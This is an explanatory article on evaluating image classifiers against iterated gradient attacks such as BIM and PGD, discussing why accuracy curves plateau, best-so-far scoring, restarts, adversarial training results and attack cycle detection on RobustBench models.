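# Accuracy under iterated gradient attacks as the number of steps grows, and what a plateau says about a defence

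## The basic iterative method and the curve of accuracy against iterations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Typically the input is a photograph that the classifier labelled correctly before the change, and the altered version looks the same to a person. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, note that classifiers err far more often on adversarial examples than on noisy images, even when the noise is a much larger change. Researchers have since proposed hundreds of defences, and the usual way to test a defence is to attack it.

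Many of these attacks work in small steps. Each step changes the input a little in a direction that should make the classifier do worse, and the attacker decides how many steps to take. The curve of accuracy under attack against the number of steps often falls and then flattens. Researchers who propose defences often cite this plateau as evidence of robustness, arguing that the remaining accuracy must be real because further steps did not reduce it. Whether that follows depends on how the attack moves and how the researchers drew the curve.

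### From one step to many

The attacks assume white-box access, which Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, define as full access to the classifier's architecture and parameters. With that access an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. The loss J(x, y) grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label y of the image x. In most of this literature it is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability.

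The perturbation budget ε also limits the size of the attacker's change to the image. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) sets out the common ways to measure that size. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, so it can stay small when many pixels each move a little. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so the permitted region is a box around the clean image in which every pixel may move by up to ε in either direction, regardless of the others. For the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of defended models, sets ε at 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 colour values of an image by 8/255 stays within the L∞ limit but gives an L2 change of about 1.74, well over the L2 limit.

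The simplest attack under L∞ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014. It takes a single step and spends the whole budget on it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Every pixel moves by ε, up if that raises the loss and down if not. For a linear loss this would be the best possible attack, because the loss is highest at a corner of the box and the signs of the gradient identify that corner. But a neural network is not linear, so the gradient at the clean image describes the loss only close to that image, and its sign may have changed by the time a pixel has moved the full distance.

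Kurakin and colleagues' remedy was to move less and look again. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at the clean image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size. Clip works on each pixel separately. It pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the legal range of 0 to 255.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but usually begins at a random point in the box. As Kim (2020) presents them in *Torchattacks*, a software library of attacks, the two methods differ under L∞ only in their starting point. The names are not used consistently. Nicolae and colleagues implement BIM as PGD with the random start switched off, and Kim's sample call for PGD also switches it off, which makes it BIM. The starting point matters for a curve because BIM follows the same path every time on a deterministic model,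 whereas PGD can follow a different one on each restart, meaning a fresh run on the same input from another starting point.

### The original number of steps

Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations. The second expression is smaller until ε = 16, where the two are equal. This gives 5 steps for a budget of ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8, and 20 for ε = 16.

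They chose the count heuristically, so that the adversarial image could reach the edge of the permitted region and the experiments needed a manageable amount of computation. Neither reason concerns convergence. A pixel that moves by 1 at each step needs ε steps to reach the edge, so the rule allows a quarter more steps than the minimum. Each step in the wrong direction uses up two of the extra steps, because another step has to undo it. A pixel can therefore still reach the edge after at most zero wrong steps at ε = 4, one at ε = 8 and two at ε = 16.

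The paper also doesn't vary the number of steps at a fixed budget ε. Its comparison of attacks, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, plots accuracy against ε, and the number of steps rises with ε. BIM did better than FGSM for budgets below 48 and then stopped improving. Because this curve flattens as ε and the number of steps grow together, it doesn't show what a hundred steps would have done at ε = 8.

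### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The goal is to measure true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so people run attacks instead.

Suppose the test set has n inputs. Let R be the set of inputs on which the model is right everywhere in the permitted region, and S the set on which a particular attack has failed. No attack can succeed on a member of R, so every member of R is also in S. The accuracy under attack, |S|/n, is therefore at least the true robust accuracy, |R|/n. This holds for any attack that stays within its budget, even a weak or buggy one.

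Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, because it produces an altered image that the model misclassifies. A failed attack may mean that the input is safe or that the attacker searched badly, and the accuracy figure counts both cases the same way. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the prediction on a given input. According to Croce and colleagues, the bounds that certificates give are often well below the true robust accuracy, especially when the model was not trained with certification in mind.

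The upper bound can be very loose. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a defence built on a diverse ensemble of networks, whose original evaluation used ten steps of PGD. Repeating that test on 100 samples left an accuracy of 48%, and increasing the number of steps to a hundred reduced it to zero. Both figures were correct upper bounds, but the first was worthless as an estimate.

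### Best-so-far and last-iterate accuracy

An attack of T steps produces T altered images for each input, and accuracy can be measured on them in two ways. Best-so-far accuracy counts an input as lost once any step so far has fooled the model. Last-iterate accuracy uses only the final image. Best-so-far accuracy is the right measure for bounding robustness, because a perturbation that fooled the model at step 12 is still a valid counterexample at step 50. It is never higher than last-iterate accuracy.

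Best-so-far accuracy cannot rise with more steps, because an input counts as misclassified once any step has fooled the model. Last-iterate accuracy can rise, because sign steps have a fixed length and may overshoot a maximum of the loss. For example, suppose a single pixel starts at 0, the step size is 1 and the budget is at least 1. The loss peaks at 0.6, and the model errs whenever the pixel is above 0.5. The first step moves the pixel to 1, where the model errs. The gradient now points back, so the second step returns the pixel to 0, where the model is right, and the two steps then repeat. Such cycles also occur in real attacks. Last-iterate accuracy on this input flips at every step, while best-so-far accuracy drops at step 1 and stays down. Over a large test set, some inputs may flip one way as others flip back, so the last-iterate curve may even look flat, at a level that is too high.

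Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the last point of the path even when an earlier one had fooled the model. They call this a silent success. When they repeated the original evaluations, it affected 23% of samples for a defence with a very noisy loss surface and 33% for a defence that randomly transforms its inputs. Fully repairing the attacks lowered the first defence's accuracy from 67% to 9% and the second's from 32% to zero. The repairs also included more steps and gradients averaged over noise, so the scoring error explains only part of the fall.

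Best-so-far accuracy never rises as the number of iterations grows, and on n test inputs it can take only the n + 1 values 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. It can therefore drop at most n times, so every best-so-far curve eventually becomes constant. This makes the usual argument from a plateau much weaker.

That reasoning applies to any defence and any attack. An attack that returns the clean image at every step produces a flat curve at the model's ordinary accuracy. A model with no defence also produces a plateau, typically at or near zero. A plateau alone is therefore not evidence about either the defence or the attack. What matters is how many steps the curve takes to flatten, at what accuracy it flattens, and how far that accuracy lies above true robust accuracy.

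It is hard to tell whether a curve has stopped falling, because no fixed number of flat steps rules out a later drop. A curve that has been flat from step 100 to step 1,000 may drop again at step 5,000. Doubling the number of steps is a common check, but it can still miss a later drop. Tracking the loss as well helps, because accuracy changes only when an input crosses a decision boundary, so it can stay flat while the attack makes steady progress on every input that is still classified correctly. Pintor and colleagues record the best loss so far for each sample and flag the run as unfinished if that value moved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps.

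Answering the third question takes more than a single curve. If the model has gradient masking, meaning that its gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples remain, the attack may stop making progress early and never resume. Accuracy and loss will then both be flat, with the measured accuracy far above the model's true robust accuracy.

### Steps that do not add up to the budget

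Some curves mislead because the attack could not have reached the edge of the permitted region. Each step moves a pixel by at most α, so after T steps from the clean image no pixel has moved by more than Tα. If Tα is less than ε, the attack has searched a smaller box than the reported one. The measured accuracy is still an upper bound on the accuracy at budget ε, but the attack tested a budget of at most Tα.

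The condition Tα ≥ ε is a minimum. Kim's sample call for BIM has ε = 4/255, α = 1/255 and 4 steps, which meets it exactly, so a pixel can reach the edge of the box only if all four steps go in the same direction. With a random start, a pixel can begin at one edge of the box and need to travel 2ε to reach the other.

A recent experiment on security data shows what happens when the path is too short. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained a small neural network to recognise malicious traffic in the UNSW-NB15 dataset of network records, with every feature rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. They attacked it with ten steps of what they call PGD and describe as repeated FGSM with projection. They tried five step sizes over nine non-zero budgets, spaced evenly up to 0.30. Their Robustness Index is the model's accuracy averaged over the range of budgets, so a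 higher score means a weaker attack. The second and third columns below are calculated from those settings for an attack that starts at the clean input.

| Step size α | Farthest reach of ten steps | Budgets out of reach (of nine) | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.674 |

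One-step FGSM, which always reaches the edge of the budget, reduced accuracy to 0.713. It was a stronger attack than the three iterative settings that could not cover the full range of budgets, but weaker than the two that could. The smallest step size barely worked as an attack. It left accuracy at 0.776, close to the 0.774 that Rajhans and Khawarev report for clean inputs, though the two figures may come from different test samples. Doubling the step size after it was large enough to reach every budget changed accuracy by only 0.005.

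Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute the pattern to clipping at small budgets, and they equate ten steps of 0.01 with a distance of 0.30. The distance is 0.10, so the ten-step attack falls short at the large budgets but has enough reach at the small ones. Reach probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the experiment changed step size and total path together and a longer step may help by itself. But the ordering matches what the arithmetic predicts, and a one-step attack that beats a ten-step one is a good reason to check the product Tα before believing any robustness figure.

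### Steps that shrink as their number grows

Rajhans and Khawarev recommend setting α = ε/T separately for each budget, which removes the shortfall, at least for pixels whose perturbation never reverses direction. The practice is old. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) gives it as the alternative to clipping, and Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, still include it in their definition of I-FGSM, another name for BIM. It may do no harm when running a single attack at one value of T, but it causes problems when plotting a curve over T.

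With a fixed step size, the first 20 steps of a 50-step BIM run are the same as a 20-step run, so one long run supplies the whole curve. With α = ε/T, the step size depends on T, so the 20-step and 50-step attacks differ from the first step and visit different points. Tao and colleagues complain that an attacker who wants to try another number of iterations has to start over. The curve also no longer records the progress of one attack. An attack that succeeds on an input at T = 20 can fail on it at T = 50, and the proof that best-so-far accuracy never rises does not apply across different values of T.

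Such a curve also tends to flatten for a reason unrelated to the defence. If an attack takes n steps of size ε/n, its total path length is exactly ε, so the clipping never acts. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) proves that, for a smooth enough loss and along a subsequence of step counts, the successive points approach a fixed continuous curve as n grows. This curve climbs the loss as fast as possible at unit speed and stops after a length of ε. The full sequence need not settle on one curve, and the paper gives an example in which two different paths both qualify because the loss ignores one of the coordinates. Where the sequence does settle, going from 100 steps to 1,000 takes ten times the computation but traces the same path more finely and ends in nearly the same place.

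That place can be well inside the box. A pixel whose gradient has the opposite sign for a tenth of the path finishes 0.8ε from its starting value however large T is, because adding steps makes each step shorter.

Weigand and colleagues note that in practice people more often keep iterating after the path has reached length ε, clipping to keep the points inside the box. They extend their L∞ result to this case, for a total path of any fixed length. So any rule that keeps Tα constant as T grows, not just a step size of ε/T, will tend to give this kind of plateau.

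A curve of accuracy against iterations can be evidence about the defence only if the experimenter fixes α and ε and records the first step at which each input fails. Even then, the early part of the curve shows accuracy under smaller perturbation budgets. With α = 1 and ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the attack can change each pixel by at most 1 per step, so before step 8 it is confined to a smaller box than the stated one. Kurakin and colleagues' rule ends the attack at step 10.

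## Adversarially trained classifiers: losses that level off within tens of steps

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples instead of clean images, and making new examples as the classifier changes. In a PGD attack on such a classifier, the loss often stops rising within a few dozen steps, and more steps then barely lower accuracy. Restarts, a different loss function or a different target have lowered accuracy further, by about one percentage point on some models and by 35 points on one.

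### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, S for the set of permitted perturbations, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss on one image the most. In the outer minimisation, the developer chooses parameters that keep this worst loss low on average. Ordinary training leaves out the inner maximisation and minimises the loss on clean images.

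An exact solution of the inner problem could serve as a certificate. If the highest cross-entropy loss in the box is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct label has more than half of the probability everywhere in the box, so no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead. At each training step they attack a batch of images with PGD and then adjust θ to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Danskin's theorem justifies this for a smooth loss and an exact inner maximum. They acknowledge that neither condition holds here, and they base their argument that the method works anyway on the steady fall in training loss.

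Adversarial training with a weak inner attack is risky because the network trains only against the perturbations that attack produces. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained five CIFAR-10 networks, using 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 PGD steps. Under a strong attack, the networks trained with one or two steps had 0.0% accuracy, while those trained with 4, 8 and 16 steps had 45.9%, 46.0% and 46.1%. Training with one or two steps had produced gradient masking, with a loss surface so jagged that short attacks failed, and four steps were enough to avoid this.

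### Twenty runs and 100,000 restarts

To test how well PGD solves the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues ran it 20 times on an image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, starting each run from a random point in the L∞ box. They did the same on CIFAR-10. The loss rose similarly in every run and levelled off after a small number of steps. The final values were close together, especially on CIFAR-10, and were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

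They then restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five images from each dataset, letting every run continue until its loss stopped rising. For a given image and network, the final losses again fell in a narrow range, with no outliers. The endpoints were about as far apart as two random points in the box would be, and the loss dipped along the straight line from one endpoint to another. So the box contains many separate local maxima, and the ones that PGD reaches have nearly the same loss.

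Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand every other attack of this kind, which in 2017 included nearly all the attacks in use. They added that their experiments can't rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss, but do suggest that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

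If a share p of random starting points leads to a much higher maximum, the chance that N restarts all miss it is (1 − p)^N. If none of 100,000 restarts on an image finds such a maximum, p is below about 0.003% at 95% confidence. This is strong evidence about where PGD goes from a random start on that image, but we learn little from it about an attacker who picks the starting point another way or climbs a different loss function. Ten images are also a small sample from which to infer the behaviour of a whole test set.

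Final losses can also concentrate in networks that aren't robust. The ordinary networks in the same experiment had almost no resistance to attack, and their final losses fell within narrow ranges too, at a much higher level. A model whose loss is perfectly flat around each image would have the narrowest range of all, because no run would change the loss. Unlike a single flat loss curve, the experiment shows that the level doesn't depend much on the starting point. It covers only L∞ boxes, although Mądry and colleagues report that their MNIST network also resists L2 perturbations.

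Losses within a narrow range can still include both correct and incorrect predictions. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct prediction and a loss above ln 10, about 2.30, guarantees an error. Between those values, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. An image whose final losses fall in this range may be classified correctly after one attack run and misclassified after the next.

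### Accuracy by number of steps and restarts

The MNIST accuracies show this. The budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the training attack took 40 steps of 0.01, and the network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly.

| PGD steps | One run | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Going from 40 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in a single run, and using 20 restarts at 40 steps lowered it by 2.8 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, since 20 runs of 40 steps use eight times as many steps as one run of 100. Accuracy for this kind of model can also fall below 89.3%. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained a similar network as a control, and 10,000 restarts lowered its accuracy from 92.7% to 88.0%.

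On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and steps of 2, Mądry and colleagues report 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under one-step FGSM, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. Seven steps move a pixel by at most 14, but the allowed range is 16 wide, so about one pixel in eight starts too far away to reach the edge the attack pushes it towards. This may explain part of the fall between 7 and 20 steps. The paper lists no run of plain PGD longer than 20 steps. A 30-step version with a different loss function left accuracy at 46.8%, and Mądry and colleagues report that other settings did not lower accuracy significantly.

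Qin and colleagues later attacked the published CIFAR-10 network much harder. They used 200 steps and 20 restarts, and replaced the sign update with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. They also replaced the cross-entropy with the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one. This attack left accuracy at 45.9%, almost exactly the old figure. Their strongest attack, which targeted each wrong class in turn, left it at 44.5%. The conjecture therefore held up well for this network. Accuracy after 20 steps of plain PGD was within 1.3 points of the result from an attack that used thousands of times as much computation.

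The first attack's result held up less well on a network that Qin and colleagues had adversarially trained themselves. That attack left 55.3% accuracy, while targeting each class in turn left 49.8%. Both attacks used the same number of steps per run, so run length doesn't explain the difference. The second attack made more runs, and each run targeted one fixed class, whereas the first attack could switch between classes during a run.

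### Why the curve flattens early

Qin and colleagues also offer an explanation for the speed. They measure how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction inside the box:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x) |

If γ were zero, the loss would be linear in the box, and BIM would go straight to the corner with the highest loss and stay there. With ε = 8 and steps of 2, this would take four steps from the clean image, or eight from the farthest random start. The curve would then be flat because the attack had found the true maximum.

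On real networks γ isn't zero, but adversarial training makes it small. In the CIFAR-10 experiment that varied the number of training steps, γ was around 10 for networks trained with one or two steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. The loss anywhere in the box can exceed the clean loss by at most |δ · ∇L(x)| + γ, so when γ is small, the maximum loss can't be much higher than a linear estimate from the gradient at the clean image.

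This would come close to a certificate if anyone knew γ exactly. But Qin and colleagues estimated it with 50 steps of PGD, and a search for a maximum can underestimate it but never overestimate it. PGD could miss the same narrow spike in the loss both when attacking the classifier and when estimating γ.

### Three flat curves with different gaps below them

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) gives a finer curve. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and two variants, TRADES and MART, which change the training loss. They attacked each network with PGD at ε = 8/255 for up to 100 steps, and with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. All values are averages over three runs.

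| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.83% | 43.00% | 42.81% | 41.63% |
| TRADES | 48.81% | 48.19% | 48.08% | 45.05% |
| MART | 49.98% | 49.66% | 49.47% | 45.10% |

The standard networks had the same accuracy at 80 steps as at 100, to the second decimal place, but AutoAttack lowered it by another 1.2 points. The further drop was 3.0 points for TRADES and 4.4 for MART. The flatter the curve, the larger this drop was. MART lost only half a point between 10 and 100 steps, the least of the three, while standard training gave the steepest curve. At 100 steps, MART also led TRADES by 1.4 points, a lead that almost disappears under AutoAttack.

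Results for three training methods on one architecture show that the slope of the curve does not measure the gap, but they are too few to establish that flatter curves generally come with larger gaps.

### A plateau in steps that restarts lowered

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) report the cleanest test of steps against restarts in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They adversarially trained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images, then on CIFAR-10 for five passes through the data. Under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, the network's accuracy was 57.4%, against 45.8% for one adversarially trained only on CIFAR-10.

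Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, who was outside the group, then lowered the same model's accuracy to 52.9% with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. The 57.2% therefore overstated the model's robustness, although a curve this flat is usually taken to mean that the attack has converged and the remaining accuracy is real.

The two figures come from different samples. Mosbach used 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy on those 1,000 without restarts. If the subset was random, the accuracy measured on it has a standard error of about 1.6 points. In that case, the 4.3-point drop is too large to be explained by the choice of images alone, but its size is uncertain by about 3 points either way.

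Restarts can succeed where extra steps fail because a single run usually settles in one part of the box. Suppose one starting point in a thousand leads to an error on some image. One run will almost certainly miss the error, and if the run has stopped making progress, another 80 steps won't help. A thousand restarts have a 63% chance of finding it. A curve of accuracy against restarts can also be misleading, since a thousand restarts would probably miss an error that only one start in a million leads to.

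Hendrycks and colleagues observed that evaluators at the time routinely used many steps but not restarts. Their main finding still holds after the correction, because the pre-trained model stayed 7.1 points ahead of the older one, even though the older one had faced a weaker attack. The robustness was mostly real, but the plateau overstated accuracy under attack by about four points.

### Two thousand steps on ImageNet

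On ImageNet the curve took longer to flatten. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed that adversarial perturbations produce noise in a network's feature maps, and that this noise grows from layer to layer. They added four blocks to a 152-layer network to smooth these maps, mainly by averaging each location with others that resemble it, and trained the whole network adversarially with 30-step PGD. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

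"Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness" tests an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier with smoothing blocks against attacks of 10 to 2,000 steps, and states that nobody had tried so strong an attack on ImageNet before. The classifier's accuracy was 55.7% after 10 steps, 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000. Without the smoothing blocks, the same network's accuracy fell from 52.5% after 10 steps to 39.2% after 2,000. The attacker gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

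The first point on this curve is too high because of the attack's settings, not the defence. The 10-step attack started at a random point in a box 32 wide and took steps of 1.6, so it could move a pixel by at most 16. Each pixel therefore had only an even chance of being able to reach the edge the attack was pushing it towards. The longer attacks used steps of 1 and did not have this limit, so the 2.9 points lost between 100 and 2,000 steps are a real, slow decline.

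The last point is also far too high. Xie and colleagues followed the custom for ImageNet and used a targeted attack, which picks one of the other classes at random and pushes the image towards it. With 1,000 classes, the target usually looks nothing like the image. Getting a classifier to label a spaniel as a fire engine is much harder than getting it to choose another breed of dog, though either would count as an error.

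Qin and colleagues attacked the published network at the same budget without fixing a target, using 200 steps and 20 restarts on the first 1,000 validation images. Accuracy fell to 7.5%, compared with 6.3% for the network without the smoothing blocks, so the blocks' advantage shrank to 1.2 points from 3.4 points at 2,000 steps. When they kept the optimiser and the restarts but chose a random target, the attack produced the target class on only 38% of images, which suggests that most of the difference came from not fixing a target.

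So 42.6% was a valid upper bound on true robust accuracy, but it was at least 35 points too high. After 2,000 steps, a single run towards a random class had achieved nearly all it could, but this did not measure how many images would be misclassified if any wrong class counted. An attack with that goal lowered accuracy much further in a tenth as many steps. Qin and colleagues doubt that a budget of 16 is a sensible test, because perturbations of that size can erase objects from a picture and add faint new ones.

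### Loss curves and failure times on Fashion-MNIST

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, examines whether the path of an attack gives information that the final accuracy does not. Durgule trained three versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. One version was trained only on clean images, and the other two were trained adversarially with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The paper measures accuracy under attack on 10,000 test images, using 20 steps of PGD with three restarts.

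| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.1 | Under attack, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For each model, Durgule also recorded one full attack run on each of 3,000 images that the model had classified correctly before the attack. The average loss stopped rising before step 20 in every case. The loss curves of the two adversarially trained models looked alike and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that models with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness, since the accuracies of these two models differ by 60 points.

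But the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1, while the 60-point difference comes from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the two models have accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%, so one would expect their losses to be similar. Durgule also recorded runs at ε = 0.2 but does not report their losses, which would probably have differed more between the models. At that budget the weaker model fails on about 90% of the images it first got right, and every misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so its average loss under attack on those images must be above 0.6. The claim may be true in other settings, but this comparison gives it little support.

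The recorded gradients tell us more about why curves flatten early. Durgule measured how closely successive gradients agree in direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The loss of the ε = 0.2 model is clearly far from linear at the start of the attack, yet its curve flattened within 20 steps. A nearly linear loss may explain some early plateaus, but evidently a loss can level off quickly without being nearly linear.

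Durgule prefers a different measure, the number of steps to failure, which is the first step at which the prediction is wrong. The clean-trained model mostly failed at the first update. The model trained at ε = 0.1 failed at steps scattered over the run, while many images stayed correctly classified throughout the attack on the model trained at ε = 0.2. Durgule describes these distributions in words and a chart, without medians. The distributions for the two adversarially trained models should overlap a good deal, because the accuracies imply that about 85% of the initially correct images stay correct on one and 89% on the other.

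Steps to failure is also another form of the best-so-far curve. Among images that the model classified correctly at first, the share that have failed by step t is one minus the best-so-far accuracy at step t. Steps to failure separates robust models from weak ones because it contains their accuracy under the attack, and it overestimates robustness whenever that accuracy does.

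## Twelve defended models on RobustBench: why the attack starts to repeat itself

A flat curve usually only suggests that an attack has stopped making progress, but for BIM this can sometimes be proved. If the attack returns to a perturbation it has already tried, it repeats the same steps from then on, so running it longer cannot change the result. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on twelve defended image classifiers. On eight of them, at least half of the unsuccessful attacks were repeating themselves within 90 steps.

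### A thousand steps on each image

Of the twelve RobustBench models, five classify ImageNet photographs, three classify CIFAR-10 images, and four classify CIFAR-100 images, which are the same small size but span 100 classes. Doldo and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps per image with a step size of ε/4, where the budget ε was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other two datasets. They call the attack PGD, but it starts at the clean image, so it is BIM. It stops at the first error, so the accuracies are best-so-far.

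The table below lists eight of the twelve models. For an image that survived the attack, the number of steps is the step at which the attack first returned to an earlier perturbation, or 1,000 if it never did. The last column gives the accuracy that RobustBench reports for each model under AutoAttack.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy after 1,000 steps | Median steps, fooled images | Median steps, surviving images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
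|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.15% | 3 | 82 | 58.48% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03% | 3 | 578 | 54.66% |
| MixedNUTS | ImageNet | 67.52% | 3 | 72 | 58.50% |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 3 | 34 | 42.67% |
| Adaptive smoothing ("edm") | CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 2 | 1,000 | 38.72% |
| Adaptive smoothing ("trades") | CIFAR-100 | 40.22% | 3 | 1,000 | 35.15% |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 3 | 442 | 59.53% |
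| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 3 | 33 | 56.66% |

Among the images the attack fooled, the median took three steps. A pixel needs four steps of ε/4 to reach the edge of the box, so at least half of these images were misclassified before any pixel could have changed by the full ε. The mean was between 3 and 8 steps on every model. A few images take far longer, and Doldo and colleagues warn that some need thousands of steps. They also attacked an undefended ImageNet network, where the median was again three steps. The defended models differ from it in how many images the attack fools, but differ little in how many steps it needs to fool them.

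### How cycle detection works

Doldo and colleagues wanted to save computation. An evaluator who runs 1,000 steps on every image spends nearly all of them on images that will survive, and cannot tell in advance which images those are. Their remedy is a small addition to the attack:

1. Start with a perturbation of zero and an empty list of visited perturbations.
2. Compute the gradient, take one sign step and clip the result to the box.
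3. If the model now errs, stop and count the image as lost.
4. If the new perturbation is already on the list, stop and count the image as surviving.
5. Otherwise add it to the list and go back to step 2, until the steps run out.

The list holds a hash of each perturbation, a short number computed from it, because the full perturbations would take too much memory. To compute the hash quickly, Doldo and colleagues multiply the perturbation by a fixed random vector and hash the resulting single number. Two different perturbations could share a hash, which would end an attack too early, but the accuracies with and without detection agreed to the second decimal place on all twelve models.

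The number of steps fell by about 90% on four of the five ImageNet models and by 95% or 96% on four of the seven CIFAR models. All of that reduction came from stopping once the attack began to repeat itself, since the ordinary attack in this comparison also stopped at the first error. On two CIFAR-100 models the number of steps fell by only 1.7%, because the attack hardly ever repeated itself within 1,000 steps.

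For the seven CIFAR models, Doldo and colleagues also report accuracy with a limit of 500 steps. On the four models with early cycles, the attack fooled no more images in the second 500 steps. On the other three, it fooled one, eight and nine more images out of 10,000, so accuracy was still falling, though too slowly to see on a chart.

### Why some perturbation must recur

With a fixed step size and clipping, the attack must eventually cycle, because it can reach only finitely many points and each point determines the next.

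If α = ε/4 and a pixel starts with a change of zero, each step adds ε/4, subtracts ε/4 or, if the gradient is exactly zero, leaves the pixel as it is. Clipping keeps the change between −ε and ε, so it can take only nine values, the multiples of ε/4 from −ε to ε. If the step does not divide the budget evenly, clipping adds a second set of values, measured in steps back from −ε or ε, and the limits on pixel brightness can add more, but the number of possible values is still finite.

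An image with d colour values then has at most N = 9^d possible perturbations. Let Φ be the rule that takes one perturbation to the next, so that δₜ₊₁ = Φ(δₜ). Among the N + 1 perturbations δ₀, δ₁, …, δ_N, at least two must be the same, because there are only N to choose from. Call them δₛ and δₜ, with s < t. A deterministic model gives the same gradient each time at the same point, so

δₛ₊₁ = Φ(δₛ) = Φ(δₜ) = δₜ₊₁

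and likewise at every later step. From step s onwards, the attack goes round the same t − s perturbations for ever. If none of the perturbations before step t fooled the model, none ever will.

The argument requires a deterministic model, one whose output for a given input involves no randomness. Croce and colleagues accept only such defences on RobustBench, so the argument covers all twelve models, including the two on which cycles were rare.

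N is too large to be a useful bound on the number of steps. It is about 10^2,931 for a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 colour values, and about 10^143,640 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The proof guarantees a cycle, but the cycle could begin at step 10,000 or at step 10 billion.

### Why cycles start within dozens of steps

Chance can't explain the early cycles either. If each update sent the attack to a random one of the 10^2931 perturbations, the birthday problem implies that the first repeat would take around 10^1466 steps, but on the WRN-70-16 model it typically took 34.

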